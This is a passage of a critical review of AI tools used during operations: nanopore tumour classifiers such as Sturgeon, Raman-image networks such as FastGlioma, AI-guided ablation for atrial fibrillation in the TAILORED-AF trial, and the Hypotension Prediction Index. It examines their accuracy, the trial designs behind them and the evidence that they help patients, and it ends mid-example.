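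The cut-off matters more. In simulations based on 68 children's tumours that the laboratory test had classified clearly, 25 minutes of sequencing gave these results:

| Cut-off | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 86.2% | 0.5% |

Doubling the sequencing time produced more correct diagnoses, but the error rate at the stricter cut-off stayed at 0.5%. At one time point, two tumours accounted for 141 of the 155 errors. The program consistently misclassified those tumours, so waiting for more data would probably not have helped.

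### Abstentions and errors

Vermeulen and colleagues then tested Sturgeon on real sequencing data, including 25 operations at two Dutch hospitals. Twenty of those patients were children.

| Test, with the 0.95 cut-off | Total | Correct | No diagnosis | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored samples | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Public sequencing runs | 415 | 252 | 155 | 8 |
| During surgery | 25 | 18 | 7 | 0 |

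The public runs are the most informative test, because another group produced the data and processed them differently. Sturgeon gave no diagnosis in 37% of these runs, but 97% of the diagnoses it gave were correct. Four of the eight errors came from repeated runs of one sample.

Without a cut-off, Sturgeon's first choice would have been right in 383 runs and wrong in 32. The cut-off held back 24 of the wrong answers and 131 of the right ones. This trade-off seems reasonable because a surgeon who gets no answer still has the frozen section and is no worse off than before, whereas a wrong diagnosis could lead the surgeon to cause unnecessary damage or leave behind tumour that should have been removed.

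During the 25 operations, results were available within 90 minutes of taking the sample. Sturgeon made no errors in 18 diagnoses, but with so few cases its true error rate could still be as high as about 15%. It abstained in the other seven cases, four times because the sample contained too few tumour cells, once because the tumour's class was missing from the training data, and twice because the tumour was highly unusual. Sturgeon may therefore be least helpful with some of the tumours that pathologists also find difficult to diagnose.

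### Later sequencing systems

Other groups have since built similar tools. *ROBIN* (Deacon, Cahyani and colleagues, 2025) describes one that classifies the tumour during surgery and gives a full molecular profile the next day. The team tested it on 30 stored tumours and a prospective group of patients. The review *Neurooncology* (2026) describes a multicentre validation of another system, Rapid-CNS², on 301 samples. This was a large test of the laboratory method, but the teams sequenced only 18 of the samples during surgery.

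*Rapid brain tumor classification from sparse epigenomic data* (Brändl, Steiger and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler program called MethyLYZR. For each tumour class, it combines the probabilities of the tags observed at each site and skips any site the sequencer hasn't read. According to *Neurooncology*, it was about 95% accurate with 7,500 sites, which a sequencer can read in about 15 minutes. That figure comes from synthetic data, so it is comparable with Sturgeon's results in simulations but not with Sturgeon's results in theatre.

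These results show that hospitals can obtain a molecular diagnosis in time, but what surgeons do with it matters more. Citing early studies from several groups, Eelkman Rooda and colleagues estimate that sequencing changes the surgical strategy in 10% to 20% of operations. They work at the Princess Máxima Center, the Dutch children's cancer hospital that supplied most of Sturgeon's first surgical cases.

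Eelkman Rooda and colleagues also describe a child whose frozen section suggested AT/RT but could not rule out an aggressive medulloblastoma. Sequencing pointed to AT/RT, and the surgeons kept working to remove the whole tumour. They acknowledge that some surgeons would have done so anyway, so although the sequencing result can add confidence, it may not have changed this operation.

*How 'Sturgeon' guides the surgeon in pediatric neuro-oncology* (Sie, Eelkman Rooda and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study from the same hospital, found that Sturgeon supported the planned approach in most cases and led to a meaningful change in others. Its use was associated with fewer repeat operations. This is the most relevant result so far for patients, but it can't show that Sturgeon caused the reduction, because imaging and surgical technique also affect how often children need a second operation.

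### AI that reads Raman images

Sequencing takes close to an hour or longer. Stimulated Raman histology is much faster. It produces a microscope image of fresh tissue without freezing or staining it. Two laser beams make molecules in the tissue vibrate, and the resulting signals show where it is rich in fat or protein. Software then colours the image to resemble an ordinary stained slide. A 3-by-3-millimetre image takes about 90 seconds, and the tissue can still be used for other tests. At New York University, the median time to a diagnosis was 3.7 minutes.

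Todd Hollon and colleagues trained a neural network on such images to recognise 13 common diagnoses. In a trial with 278 patients, it was right in 94.6% of cases, while pathologists using conventional slides were right in 93.9%, according to the review *Raman spectroscopy*. The difference amounts to about two patients. (Hou and colleagues, who include Hollon, give 93.1% for the program, which would still put it level with the pathologists.)

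Newer programs have narrower tasks. RapidLymphoma detects lymphoma of the brain, which doctors usually treat with drugs instead of removing it. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 97.8%. DeepGlioma predicts three genetic markers of glioma, a common group of brain tumours, from the tissue's appearance rather than by sequencing. Its accuracy averaged 93.3% in 153 patients. *Shining a light on brain tumors* (2026) still describes such molecular platforms as investigational.

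### FastGlioma and the tumour left behind

A surgeon also needs to know where the tumour ends, but gliomas spread into the surrounding brain with no clear edge. Kondepudi, Pekmezci and colleagues (2024) describe a tool called FastGlioma in *Foundation models for fast, label-free detection of glioma infiltration*. It uses Raman images of tissue samples from the edge of the surgical cavity, and takes less than ten seconds to score each sample from 0 (normal brain) to 1 (dense tumour).

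The developers first trained it on about 4 million small, unlabelled image areas so it could learn the general features of tissue. They then used about 100 images that pathologists had graded on a four-level scale from normal to dense tumour.

Researchers tested FastGlioma on samples from 220 patients in San Francisco, New York and Vienna. Its average area under the curve was 92.1%. This measure is the probability that a program scores a sample with more tumour higher than one with less, so guessing would give 50%. Results at individual centres ranged from 88.6% in Vienna to 92.9% in New York.

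Kondepudi and colleagues also compared FastGlioma with existing guidance on 624 samples from 129 of these patients. One existing method uses MRI scans. The other is 5-ALA, a drug that makes tumour tissue glow under blue light. For telling normal brain from dense tumour, the area under the curve was:

| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| FastGlioma | 98.1% |
| 5-ALA fluorescence | 89.0% |
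| MRI, bright area on a FLAIR scan | 76.3% |
| MRI, area that takes up contrast dye | 71.8% |

FastGlioma missed dense tumour in at least one sample from 5 of the 129 patients, compared with 31 for the existing methods. Kondepudi and colleagues call the comparison a simulated trial because FastGlioma did not guide the operations. Hou and colleagues omit that qualification and write that 3.8% of patients "in the FastGlioma arm had dense residual tumor", compared with 24.0% in the other arm. Both "arms" were the same 129 patients, and the percentages are the proportion of patients with at least one misread sample. They don't measure how much tumour surgeons left behind.

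The comparison also favours FastGlioma because it leaves out samples with sparse or doubtful tumour, where a surgeon is most likely to need help. The count of missed tumours doesn't include false alarms, which could lead a surgeon to remove healthy brain. MRI and 5-ALA also cover much more of the cavity than a handful of samples. A surgeon might sensibly use the 5-ALA glow to choose where to sample and FastGlioma to check what the sample contains.

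### What a pathologist can check

Clinicians have a better chance of catching an error in tissue diagnosis than in live marking of anatomy, because a second expert can examine the removed sample while the surgeon continues with safer parts of the operation. At the Princess Máxima Center, staff split each sample between frozen section and sequencing, and the pathologist combines the two results before advising the surgeon. The pathologist looks at the shape of the cells while Sturgeon uses the DNA, so a mistake in one won't necessarily appear in the other.

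This check works well for broad categories but less well for subtypes that look alike under the microscope. If the frozen section shows lymphoma and the sequencer indicates AT/RT, the pathologist knows that something is wrong. But one of the two tumours behind most of Sturgeon's simulated errors was a group 4 medulloblastoma that it classified as group 3, and a frozen section that shows only "embryonal tumour" could not reveal that mistake. Eelkman Rooda and colleagues consider group 4 the medulloblastoma subgroup in which confirming the type could most plausibly justify removing more tumour.

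Vermeulen and colleagues suggest that a cut-off below 0.95 might be enough when a pathologist reviews the result. This suggestion calls for caution because a lower cut-off would let through more errors, and the pathologist may catch those between tumour families but miss those within a family. Sturgeon's workflow also provides a plot of missing or extra stretches of chromosome as evidence. For example, the loss of parts of chromosomes 1 and 19 distinguishes one kind of glioma from another, but short sequencing runs detect the loss on chromosome 19 less reliably.

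A pathologist can look at the same Raman images as the program. In a blinded study at the University of Miami that Hou and colleagues cite, diagnoses from Raman images agreed closely with those from conventional slides. FastGlioma also produces a heat map of suspicious areas by comparing each part of the image with about ten examples that doctors chose. The map shows the pathologist where to look, but it is calculated separately from the score and may not show what produced it.

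FastGlioma's score indicates how much tumour is present, not how certain that estimate is. A score of 0.5 means an intermediate amount, and the estimate could be very certain or very uncertain. Sturgeon's explicit "no diagnosis" is easier to interpret.

After the operation, the laboratory can test the tissue thoroughly and show whether the AI was right. This is a much firmer reference standard than a vote among surgeons watching a video, and a hospital can use it to track errors case by case. But it is not completely independent of Sturgeon, because the laboratory classifier that confirmed some of Sturgeon's diagnoses is an updated version of one built from the same 2,801 profiles as Sturgeon. Both could therefore fail on a tumour type missing from that collection. Pathologists reduce this risk by also using the tissue's appearance and other genetic tests to make the final diagnosis.

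### Wrong samples, missing classes and late results

A tumour can differ from one part to another. If the surgeon samples an unrepresentative part, splitting the sample does not help because both tests would examine the same tissue. Too much normal tissue in a sample is less dangerous because Sturgeon usually abstains. In 6 of 44 children's tumours, pathologists estimated that less than half of the sample was tumour, and simulations suggest that longer sequencing would not solve this. A surgeon should not take a "control tissue" result as evidence that the area is free of tumour.

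The list of known tumours also keeps growing. Sturgeon's training data follow a 2018 classification with 91 classes, whereas Brändl and colleagues cite a newer laboratory classifier with up to 184 categories. When Vermeulen and colleagues tested Sturgeon on types missing from its training data, its confidence was usually low. But the formula divides all the probability among the known classes, so an unfamiliar tumour can still receive a high score. Even known types can be difficult to identify. *Diagnostic evaluation of long-read nanopore sequencing for pediatric CNS tumors* (2026) found high agreement with final diagnoses overall, but continuing difficulties with diffuse gliomas.

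A correct diagnosis is less useful if it arrives late. Surgeons rarely stop to wait for a result, so Eelkman Rooda and colleagues send tissue as soon as they expose the tumour, to get the diagnosis before they reach the edges next to critical structures. If the first sample fails, a second may take another hour or more, and by then the surgeon may have had to decide how to proceed without a diagnosis.

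### Whether knowing the type helps patients

A correct and timely diagnosis helps only if doctors know how much tumour to remove for that type, and for many types the evidence on this is weak. Most studies compare past patients who had all of their tumour removed with those who did not. Surgeons can more often remove all of a tumour when it is easy to reach, and patients with such tumours might have done better anyway. The link between complete removal and survival is stronger in AT/RT, but the evidence comes from the same kind of study.

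In medulloblastoma, the usual threshold for remaining tumour is 1.5 square centimetres on a scan, which Eelkman Rooda and colleagues say is difficult or impossible to judge during surgery. Features such as certain gene changes or spread of the cancer can affect the outlook more than the subgroup does, and the rapid test cannot yet identify them.

There is no good evidence yet that FastGlioma improves survival or function. Hou and colleagues suggest that such guidance could prolong survival, citing one patient in whom it found tumour at the edge of the cavity, where the cancer later returned. The case supports the accuracy of the reading, but detecting the tumour did not prevent the recurrence. Clinical trials have shown that MRI guidance and 5-ALA help surgeons remove more tumour, and FastGlioma needs the same kind of trial.

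Eelkman Rooda and colleagues warn that hospitals are adopting sequencing faster than researchers are producing strong evidence, and that a controlled trial will become harder once surgeons regard sequencing as standard. They propose introducing it at hospitals in stages, or recording what the surgeon intended to do and comparing that with what the surgeon did. They also want studies to measure neurological damage, repeat operations and patients' reports of how they are doing. If a surgeon stops earlier because Sturgeon identifies a less threatening tumour, a child may still be able to speak and walk normally, a benefit that survival figures would not show.

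## Atrial fibrillation: a trial of AI-chosen ablation targets

In catheter ablation, a cardiologist passes thin tubes through a vein into the heart and uses heat, cold or electricity to make scars that block abnormal electrical impulses, as Hodson (2026) explains in *After Stroke and AFib, Restoring Heart Rhythm May Lower Stroke Recurrence Risk*. Ablation is not open surgery, but it matters here because a large randomised trial has tested software that changes the plan during the procedure, and followed the patients for a year. The developers of the gallbladder, pituitary and brain tumour systems have published nothing comparable.

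### How the software picks a target

In atrial fibrillation (AF), disorganised electrical activity makes the heart's upper chambers, the atria, quiver instead of beating regularly. Stray signals from the pulmonary veins, which bring blood from the lungs to the left atrium, often trigger AF. In the standard procedure, pulmonary vein isolation (PVI), the cardiologist makes rings of scar around the veins so that these signals can't spread.

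PVI works well for AF that comes and goes, but it gives lasting freedom from persistent AF in only about half of patients, probably because the atrial tissue has changed and can keep the AF going. Cardiologists have tried ablating more of the atrium, for example along fixed lines or wherever an MRI scan shows scarring. But large randomised trials found no consistent benefit over PVI alone, according to Heil, Dagres and colleagues (2025), in *AI-guided spatiotemporal dispersion mapping for individualized ablation in an all-comer cohort*.

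The French company Volta Medical makes software that looks for a pattern called spatiotemporal dispersion. The cardiologist moves a catheter with many electrodes around the atria, and each neighbouring pair of electrodes records the electrical activity at one spot. Dispersion means at least three adjacent pairs are active one after another, and together their activity spans the whole AF cycle. If a cycle lasts 180 milliseconds, one pair might be active for the first 60, the next pair for the middle 60 and another for the last 60. This suggests that a signal is circling in that area and may be sustaining the AF.

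A supplement to the trial paper by Deisenhofer and colleagues (2025) describes how the software works. One model analyses 65 measured features of each signal, and a neural network analyses the signal separately. The software averages their two probabilities, weighting them by how well the two agree, and colours the electrodes on a diagram of the catheter. The operator marks the coloured areas on a three-dimensional map of the heart.

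Volta trained the models on 275,020 recordings that experts had labelled. In one test, five heart-rhythm specialists independently labelled 14,490 other recordings. The software's median probability of dispersion was 0.02 for recordings where no specialist saw dispersion, 0.42 where one did and 0.83 where all five did. The software's output therefore agreed fairly well with the specialists' labels, but this test can't show that ablating a marked site helps the patient.

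### The trial

The TAILORED-AF trial enrolled patients whose AF had lasted at least three months despite drug treatment and who had never had an ablation. *Artificial intelligence for individualized treatment of persistent atrial fibrillation* (Deisenhofer, Albenque and colleagues, 2025) reports on 370 patients treated by 51 operators at 26 centres in five countries. The investigators randomly assigned 187 patients to PVI plus ablation of the sites the software marked, and 183 to PVI alone.

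Neither the patients nor the specialists who checked their heart recordings for a relapse knew which procedure each patient had received, but the operators had to know. Deisenhofer and colleagues call this design double-blind, while Volta calls it single-blind in a summary that the US regulator, the FDA (2025), released with its decision on the software.

| Result | AI-guided ablation plus PVI | PVI alone |
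|---|---|---|
| Free of AF after one procedure | 88% | 70% |
| Free of any atrial arrhythmia after one procedure | 60% | 60% |
| Free of any atrial arrhythmia after one or two procedures | 76% | 71% |
| Patients who had a repeat procedure | 50 of 180 | 38 of 177 |
| Average procedure time | 178 minutes | 92 minutes |
| Share of the left atrium ablated | 31% | 17% |
| Patients with a major procedural complication | 5 of 187 | 5 of 183 |
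| Patients with a minor procedural complication | 15 of 187 | 6 of 183 |

The rhythm results cover months 4 to 12 after the procedure, as relapses in the first three months did not count. The first row shows the primary outcome. The difference is large, with one more patient free of AF for every five or six treated, and is very unlikely to be due to chance (hazard ratio 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.57).

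The differences in the next three rows could be due to chance, and so could the difference in minor complications. Most of the minor complications were excess fluid, or inflammation or fluid around the heart. Volta itself, however, presumes that the longer procedure caused the extra complications.

### Why the choice of endpoint matters

The trial would have failed if its primary outcome had been freedom from any atrial arrhythmia after one procedure. In the AI-guided group, about 12% of patients had AF again, but 40% had some kind of atrial arrhythmia. So about 28% had only another kind, mostly atrial tachycardia (a fast but regular rhythm), compared with about 10% in the PVI group. The additional ablation prevented AF in many patients, but it increased the number with atrial tachycardia by about as much.

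Deisenhofer and colleagues reply that atrial tachycardia is a step towards a normal rhythm, because doctors understand it better than AF and can treat it more easily. In the AI-guided group, 43 of the 50 repeat procedures were for atrial tachycardia, and the operators stopped it every time. In the PVI group, 29 of 38 were for AF. The argument is reasonable, but it means some patients need a second procedure to get the full benefit. Even after up to two procedures, the AI-guided group was ahead by only 76% to 71%.

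The trial's registration, *Tailored vs. Anatomical Ablation Strategy for Persistent Atrial Fibrillation (Tailored-AF)* (2021), lists freedom from AF as the primary outcome and freedom from any arrhythmia as secondary, so there is no sign that the investigators chose the more flattering result afterwards. The investigators also found fewer arrhythmias of any kind after a single AI-guided procedure among patients who had been in AF for at least six months and whose treatment and follow-up kept to the protocol. This evidence is weaker because it comes from 156 patients and the investigators did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made.

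The primary outcome also counted patients as successes if they were free of AF while taking drugs to control their rhythm. According to figures Volta gave the FDA, 91 of 180 patients in the AI-guided group (51%) and 82 of 177 in the PVI group (46%) stayed free of AF without such drugs after the first three months. This difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI-guided procedure, since some of the patients took the drugs for atrial tachycardia, but it matters to patients who hope to stop taking them.

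Quality of life improved in both groups, and Volta reported to the FDA that the improvements did not differ significantly. A better rhythm doesn't always make patients feel better. Live Well News' *Ablation for atrial fibrillation did not clearly beat a sham* (2026) describes a trial in which 262 patients had either an ablation or a sham procedure. More of the ablation group stayed in a normal rhythm, but both groups felt better at six months, and the difference in improvement could have been due to chance. An earlier, smaller trial did find a clear benefit.

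### Validating a strategy or an algorithm's advice

TAILORED-AF compared two strategies that differed in much more than the software. In the AI-guided group, operators ablated almost twice as much of the left atrium as in the PVI group. They joined the ablated areas to nearby scars or heart valves, tried to keep ablating until the AF stopped, and then treated any atrial tachycardia that appeared. In the PVI group, the protocol did not allow extra lines of ablation during the first procedure.

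The trial therefore validates the whole strategy. To validate the software's advice, researchers would have to show that marked sites are better places to ablate than unmarked ones. Suppose the software marks 20 sites and only five of them sustain the AF. An operator who ablates all 20 will stop the AF, so the strategy will succeed, even though 15 of the marks were wrong and the patient has needless scars. A commentary from the European Society of Cardiology raises this concern about unnecessary damage and notes that the trial had no group that received extra ablation without AI.

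Deisenhofer and colleagues point out that earlier trials of more extensive ablation mostly failed to improve on PVI. That makes the amount of ablation less likely to explain the whole gain. But those trials had different patients and protocols, and none of them matched the amount of tissue ablated in TAILORED-AF.

There is also some evidence that dispersion is a good target when doctors find it by eye. Heil and colleagues cite a study of 105 patients in which 85% were free of arrhythmia 18 months after such an ablation, compared with 59% after a conventional one. If that result holds, targeting dispersion may matter more than using software to find it. Deisenhofer called AI "pivotal" to the result when she presented the trial, according to Healio's *AI-guided cardiac ablation improves 1-year outcomes in persistent atrial fibrillation* (2024). She may be right, because few of the 51 operators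 could probably have read the signals as consistently on their own, but the trial had no comparison group in which doctors chose dispersion sites by eye.

Different control groups would answer different questions:

| Control group | What a comparison with AI-guided ablation would test |
|---|---|
| PVI alone, as in TAILORED-AF | The whole package |
| PVI plus an equal amount of ablation at standard sites | Whether marked sites are better targets |
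| PVI plus ablation of dispersion sites that a cardiologist finds by eye | Whether the software adds anything to expert reading |

A further trial could test whether the gain comes from the extra ablation or from the choice of sites. Investigators could map every patient with the software, then randomise them to ablation of the marked sites or of the same area elsewhere, at standard sites. A success rate near 88% in the second group would suggest that the extra ablation accounts for the gain, and a rate near 70% would suggest that the choice of sites does.

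The software might not easily outperform treating the same regions in every patient. It found dispersion in the roof of the left atrium in 94% of patients, in the back wall in 86% and in the front wall in 84%. A cardiologist who treated those three regions in everyone would probably cover many of the same sites without AI. Trials can compare ways of choosing sites. EP Edge Journal Watch describes one in patients with heart failure that compared ablation guided by anatomy, by electrical signals and by both.

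### What the operator could check

The screen shows the raw electrical signals as well as the coloured marks, so an operator can look at the recording behind each mark. This reveals more of the basis for the AI's output than a tick for the critical view of safety does. But the review *AI in the EP lab* describes dispersion as difficult to identify by eye, and the specialists who labelled the test recordings had almost unlimited time, while an operator has much less during a procedure.

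The operator could also map the same area again. Heil and colleagues did this in six patients, after restoring a normal rhythm and then deliberately restarting the AF. The average number of marks fell from 24 to 14, and three patients had marks in new places. Many sites reappeared, and part of the drop may be because the second maps took less time. Still, the same software can give a different plan for the same heart within one procedure. Heil and colleagues therefore ablated only the sites that appeared on both maps.

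A voltage map, which shows scarred tissue as areas of weak signal, offers a partial check on the software. Heil and colleagues found dispersion in 24 patients, and in 14 of them all of it lay within areas of weak signal. In the other ten, some lay outside. The software is meant to find sites that a voltage map misses, so a disagreement doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

Operators can see whether AF stops during ablation, which is faster feedback than most surgeons get. It stopped in 66% of the AI-guided group and 15% of the PVI group, though stopping it was a goal only in the AI-guided protocol. If AF stops, the operator learns that the ablation so far has had an effect, but not which sites mattered. Within the AI-guided group, patients whose AF stopped were no more likely to be free of AF a year later, although they were more likely to be free of all atrial arrhythmias. If AF continued,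 operators were supposed to map again and ablate the remaining marked sites, although the poor response might also have been a reason to doubt the marks.

Operators had little room to disagree with the software because the protocol called for them to ablate every zone it marked. Deisenhofer and colleagues excluded 88 patients from their stricter analysis for major departures from the protocol, but 46 of them were excluded because they had too few heart recordings. They do not report how many marked zones operators left alone, or how many unmarked ones they ablated on their own judgement. Without those counts, readers can't tell whether operators ever caught a wrongly marked zone, or whether patients did better when operators followed the software more closely.

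### Funding and later studies

Volta paid for the trial and designed it with input from a steering committee of doctors. An independent company ran the main analysis, independent specialists judged the heart recordings, and Deisenhofer had the final say on the paper. These are good safeguards against biased results, but they don't address the trial's main limitation, its choice of comparison. Volta will not share the patient data, citing privacy law, so outsiders can't check whether patients with more ablation did better.

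The investigators used a version of the software frozen in 2020. In May 2025, after reviewing the trial, the FDA let Volta remove a statement that the software's clinical significance had not been established. The software is still approved only to help doctors mark dispersion on a map. The FDA (2025) cleared a successor, AF-Xplorer II, in September 2025.

Later studies have not separated the effect of the software's advice from that of the extra ablation. Hummel, Zei and colleagues (2026), in *Reablation of atrial fibrillation targeting electrogram dispersion in patients with isolated veins*, treated patients whose AF had returned although their pulmonary veins were still isolated. A year later, 77 of 93 (83%) were free of AF and 65 (70%) were free of any atrial arrhythmia. These results are encouraging for patients with few good options, but the study had no control group. Heil and colleagues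 had worse results in a smaller group, most of whom had also had earlier ablations. An arrhythmia returned within months in 9 of 15 patients with persistent AF, but these operators treated only the left atrium and ablated fewer sites.

Volta is also sponsoring an observational registry of 400 US patients, according to Decentrialz's *Clinical and Healthcare Outcomes From Real-World Use in the United States*, which may reveal uncommon complications. A five-year follow-up of the TAILORED-AF patients was still recruiting in May 2026, according to TrialX's *Long-Term Evaluation of TAILORED Vs Anatomical Ablation Strategy for Persistent Atrial Fibrillation*. The follow-up will record quality of life and could show whether patients who developed atrial tachycardia eventually return to a lasting normal rhythm. But doctors may now use any technique for repeat procedures, whichever group the patient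 was in, so differences between the groups will reflect the original treatment less over time.

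## Blood pressure: predicting hypotension under anaesthesia

The Hypotension Prediction Index warns anaesthetists that a patient's blood pressure is likely to fall within minutes. Of the 19 prospective studies in the review *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications* (2026), 11 concern this product. Its manufacturer, Edwards Lifesciences, fully or partly funded seven of these. The trials are now large enough to test for effects on patients' health, but researchers still dispute whether the index predicts hypotension any better than the blood-pressure reading already on the screen.

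### From pressure wave to score

Hypotension means low blood pressure. During an operation, anaesthetic drugs lower the pressure by relaxing the blood vessels, and bleeding can lower it further. Anaesthetists mostly watch the mean arterial pressure, which is the average over each heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Studies of the index usually count a mean below 65 mmHg for at least a minute as hypotension. *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (Davies, Sessler and colleagues, 2024) pooled data from 2,022 patients, most of them having surgery, and found that 83% had at least one episode.

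Low blood pressure may deprive the kidneys and heart of blood. *Association of intraoperative hypotension and acute kidney injury in noncardiac surgery patients* describes a European registry in which about one patient in ten had kidney injury within three days of surgery. Hypotension was linked to these injuries even after the researchers allowed for age, general health and existing kidney disease. But frail patients may have both unstable pressure and vulnerable kidneys, so the link doesn't prove that raising the pressure would protect their kidneys.

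The index uses the pressure wave of each heartbeat, recorded by a catheter in an artery or a cuff on a finger. Feras Hatib and colleagues, who published it in 2018, examined 3,022 features of the wave and about 2.6 million combinations, and kept 23. A logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, turns these into a score from 0 to 100. The alarm usually sounds above 85.

Edwards keeps the score's formula secret. An anaesthetist shouldn't read a score of 85 as an 85% chance of hypotension. The developers left out many readings that were not followed by hypotension, so the score probably overstates the risk.

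### The treatment that goes with the alarm

The alarm doesn't identify a cause, so most trials pair it with a treatment protocol. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, describe the one in the HYT trial, the largest so far. When the score passed 80, the anaesthetist looked at further measurements that the monitor derives from the pressure wave:

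- Stroke volume variation is how much the blood pumped per beat changes as the ventilator inflates the lungs. A high value suggests that the patient would benefit from fluid, which the HYT anaesthetists gave 250 ml at a time.
- The maximum rate at which pressure rises during a beat reflects how strongly the heart contracts. If it is low, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat may help.
- Systemic vascular resistance is low when the blood vessels are too relaxed. The treatment is a vasopressor, a drug that tightens them.
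- Dynamic arterial elastance helps to show whether pumping more blood would raise the pressure.

The thresholds vary. *Year in Review 2025* describes a lung surgery trial in which anaesthetists acted at a score of 70 and continued giving fluid only if the blood pumped per beat rose by at least 10%. Like the ablation trial, most of these trials test a package, which here includes an alarm, extra measurements and a plan for using them.

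### Trials that counted minutes of low pressure

Most trials measure hypotension by its time-weighted average. Researchers multiply how far blood pressure falls below 65 mmHg by the minutes it stays there, then divide by the length of the operation in minutes. A patient who spends 20 minutes of a four-hour operation at 60 mmHg scores 5 × 20 / 240, or about 0.42 mmHg.

The Dutch HYPE trial randomised patients at a single hospital. Its protocol, *The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery*, describes connecting the monitor in both groups but covering it completely in the control group. Ahmed and colleagues report that, among 60 patients, the median time-weighted hypotension was 0.10 mmHg with the index and 0.44 mmHg without it (P = 0.001). In a four-hour operation, these values are equivalent to about 5 and 21 minutes at 60 mmHg.

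Kamal Maheshwari and colleagues did not find this effect in a larger trial at two US centres, also published in 2020. All 214 patients had the monitor, but anaesthetists could see the index in only one group. According to Research Square, the groups did not differ in hypotension below 65 mmHg or at lower thresholds.

Later trials mostly resemble HYPE. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (Tsoumpa and colleagues, 2021) found, in 99 patients, a median time-weighted average of hypotension of 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg without it. The index group also received more vasopressor and had more hypertension.

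Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes*, pooled seven trials with 617 patients. They estimated that using the index reduces the time a patient spends below 65 mmHg by about 20 minutes per operation (95% confidence interval 8 to 33). They rated the risk of bias in these measurements as high because the anaesthetists knew which patients were being managed with the index. A separate meta-analysis, *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods*, also found less hypotension with the index, but there were signs that studies with disappointing results had not been published.

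### Whether adherence explains the conflict

Maheshwari and colleagues suggested that anaesthetists in their trial had not acted on the alarms. According to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, this may have been because the warning was short, the treatment algorithm was complex, or the anaesthetists simply ignored the alert. Poor adherence to such algorithms is common. *HPI Smart Alerts and Smart Trends to Improve Compliance* (2025) puts compliance in earlier trials at around 50%.

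This explanation is plausible, since an alarm that nobody acts on can't change the patient's blood pressure. But it doesn't show that the product would work in ordinary use, where anaesthetists are also busy and sometimes sceptical. Some of the ignored alarms may also have been false, and anaesthetists would have been right to ignore those. To find out, investigators would have to record why anaesthetists didn't act on an alarm.

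A small trial in major facial surgery, *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy*, suggests that a protocol using the index can reduce hypotension even without perfect adherence. The trial had three groups of about 25 patients each: usual care, a treatment protocol without the index, and a protocol with it. Hypotension fell only in the group with the index, although adherence to the protocols was just 64% to 71%.

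This is better evidence for the alarm than a comparison with usual care, because both protocol groups had a treatment plan. But an alarm also makes anaesthetists watch blood pressure more closely, and a simple alarm at 75 mmHg might do the same. To show what the index adds, a trial would need to compare it with that simple alarm, using the same treatment plan in both groups.

### Kidney injury and death

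No trial of the index has shown that it reduces organ injury or deaths. The HYT trial was the most serious attempt, with 917 abdominal surgery patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. All the hospitals already had experience with the index.

| Result | Index-guided care (459 patients) | Usual care (458 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 28 (6.1%) | 32 (7.0%) |
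| Any complication | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 5 | 4 |
| Drugs to support blood pressure | 89.1% | 76.9% |

The difference in kidney injury could easily be due to chance (risk ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49), so a modest benefit or a modest harm is still possible. The investigators planned the trial to detect a halving of the rate from 10% to 5%, which was optimistic. If the true rates are 7.0% and 6.1%, a trial would need about 12,000 patients per group to detect the difference, according to the formula used earlier for bile duct injuries.

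The HYT investigators did not collect blood-pressure readings during the operations or data on adherence to the protocol, so we can't tell whether the index failed to reduce hypotension in this trial or reduced it without helping the kidneys. The extra drug use shows that anaesthetists treated the two groups differently, so they didn't simply ignore the alarms.

The meta-analysis led by Ripollés-Melchor adds little certainty on this point. It pooled kidney results from 1,310 patients, 70% of whom came from HYT, and found no clear difference (odds ratio 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.13). In the lung-surgery trial, the index reduced hypotension, but kidney injury occurred in 5 of 75 patients with the index and 3 of 71 without it. Edwards sponsored a trial whose main outcome was complications from poor blood flow, according to trials.co's *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP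 Trial* (2021). That trial ended early, in December 2022, with 407 participants.

Besides poor adherence, another possible reason for these results is that preventing brief hypotension does less for patients than the registry studies suggest. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) describes two trials, IMPROVE-multi and PRETREAT, in which other ways of managing blood pressure did not improve outcomes. In IMPROVE-multi, investigators randomly assigned 1,142 patients to management tailored to the individual or to a comparison group. The PRETREAT investigators tested management based on the patient's risk of hypotension.

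ReachMD reports similar results from a 2026 meta-analysis of 15 trials with 15,603 adults, in which higher blood pressure targets brought no clear overall benefit. An earlier trial, INPRESS, found less organ dysfunction when targets were set for each patient, so the question is still open. But if preventing hypotension makes little difference to patients, predicting it better can't help them much.

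### How the choice of test data flattered the index

Hatib and colleagues reported an area under the curve of 0.95 for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At one threshold, the index appeared to detect more than 60% of episodes with almost no false alarms.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022), in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*, doubted this and traced it to how the developers had chosen their data. For an event, the developers took a reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode of hypotension, whatever the pressure was at the time. For a non-event, they took the middle of a 30-minute period in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg. The data therefore included a reading of 72 mmHg only if hypotension followed, and left out patients whose pressure hovered at 72 and then recovered.

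Suppose a plain alarm sounds whenever the current pressure is 75 mmHg or lower, and someone tests it on 1,000 readings:

| Current pressure | Hypotension follows | No hypotension follows |
|---|---|---|
| 75 mmHg or lower (alarm) | 80 | 120 |
| Above 75 mmHg (no alarm) | 20 | 780 |
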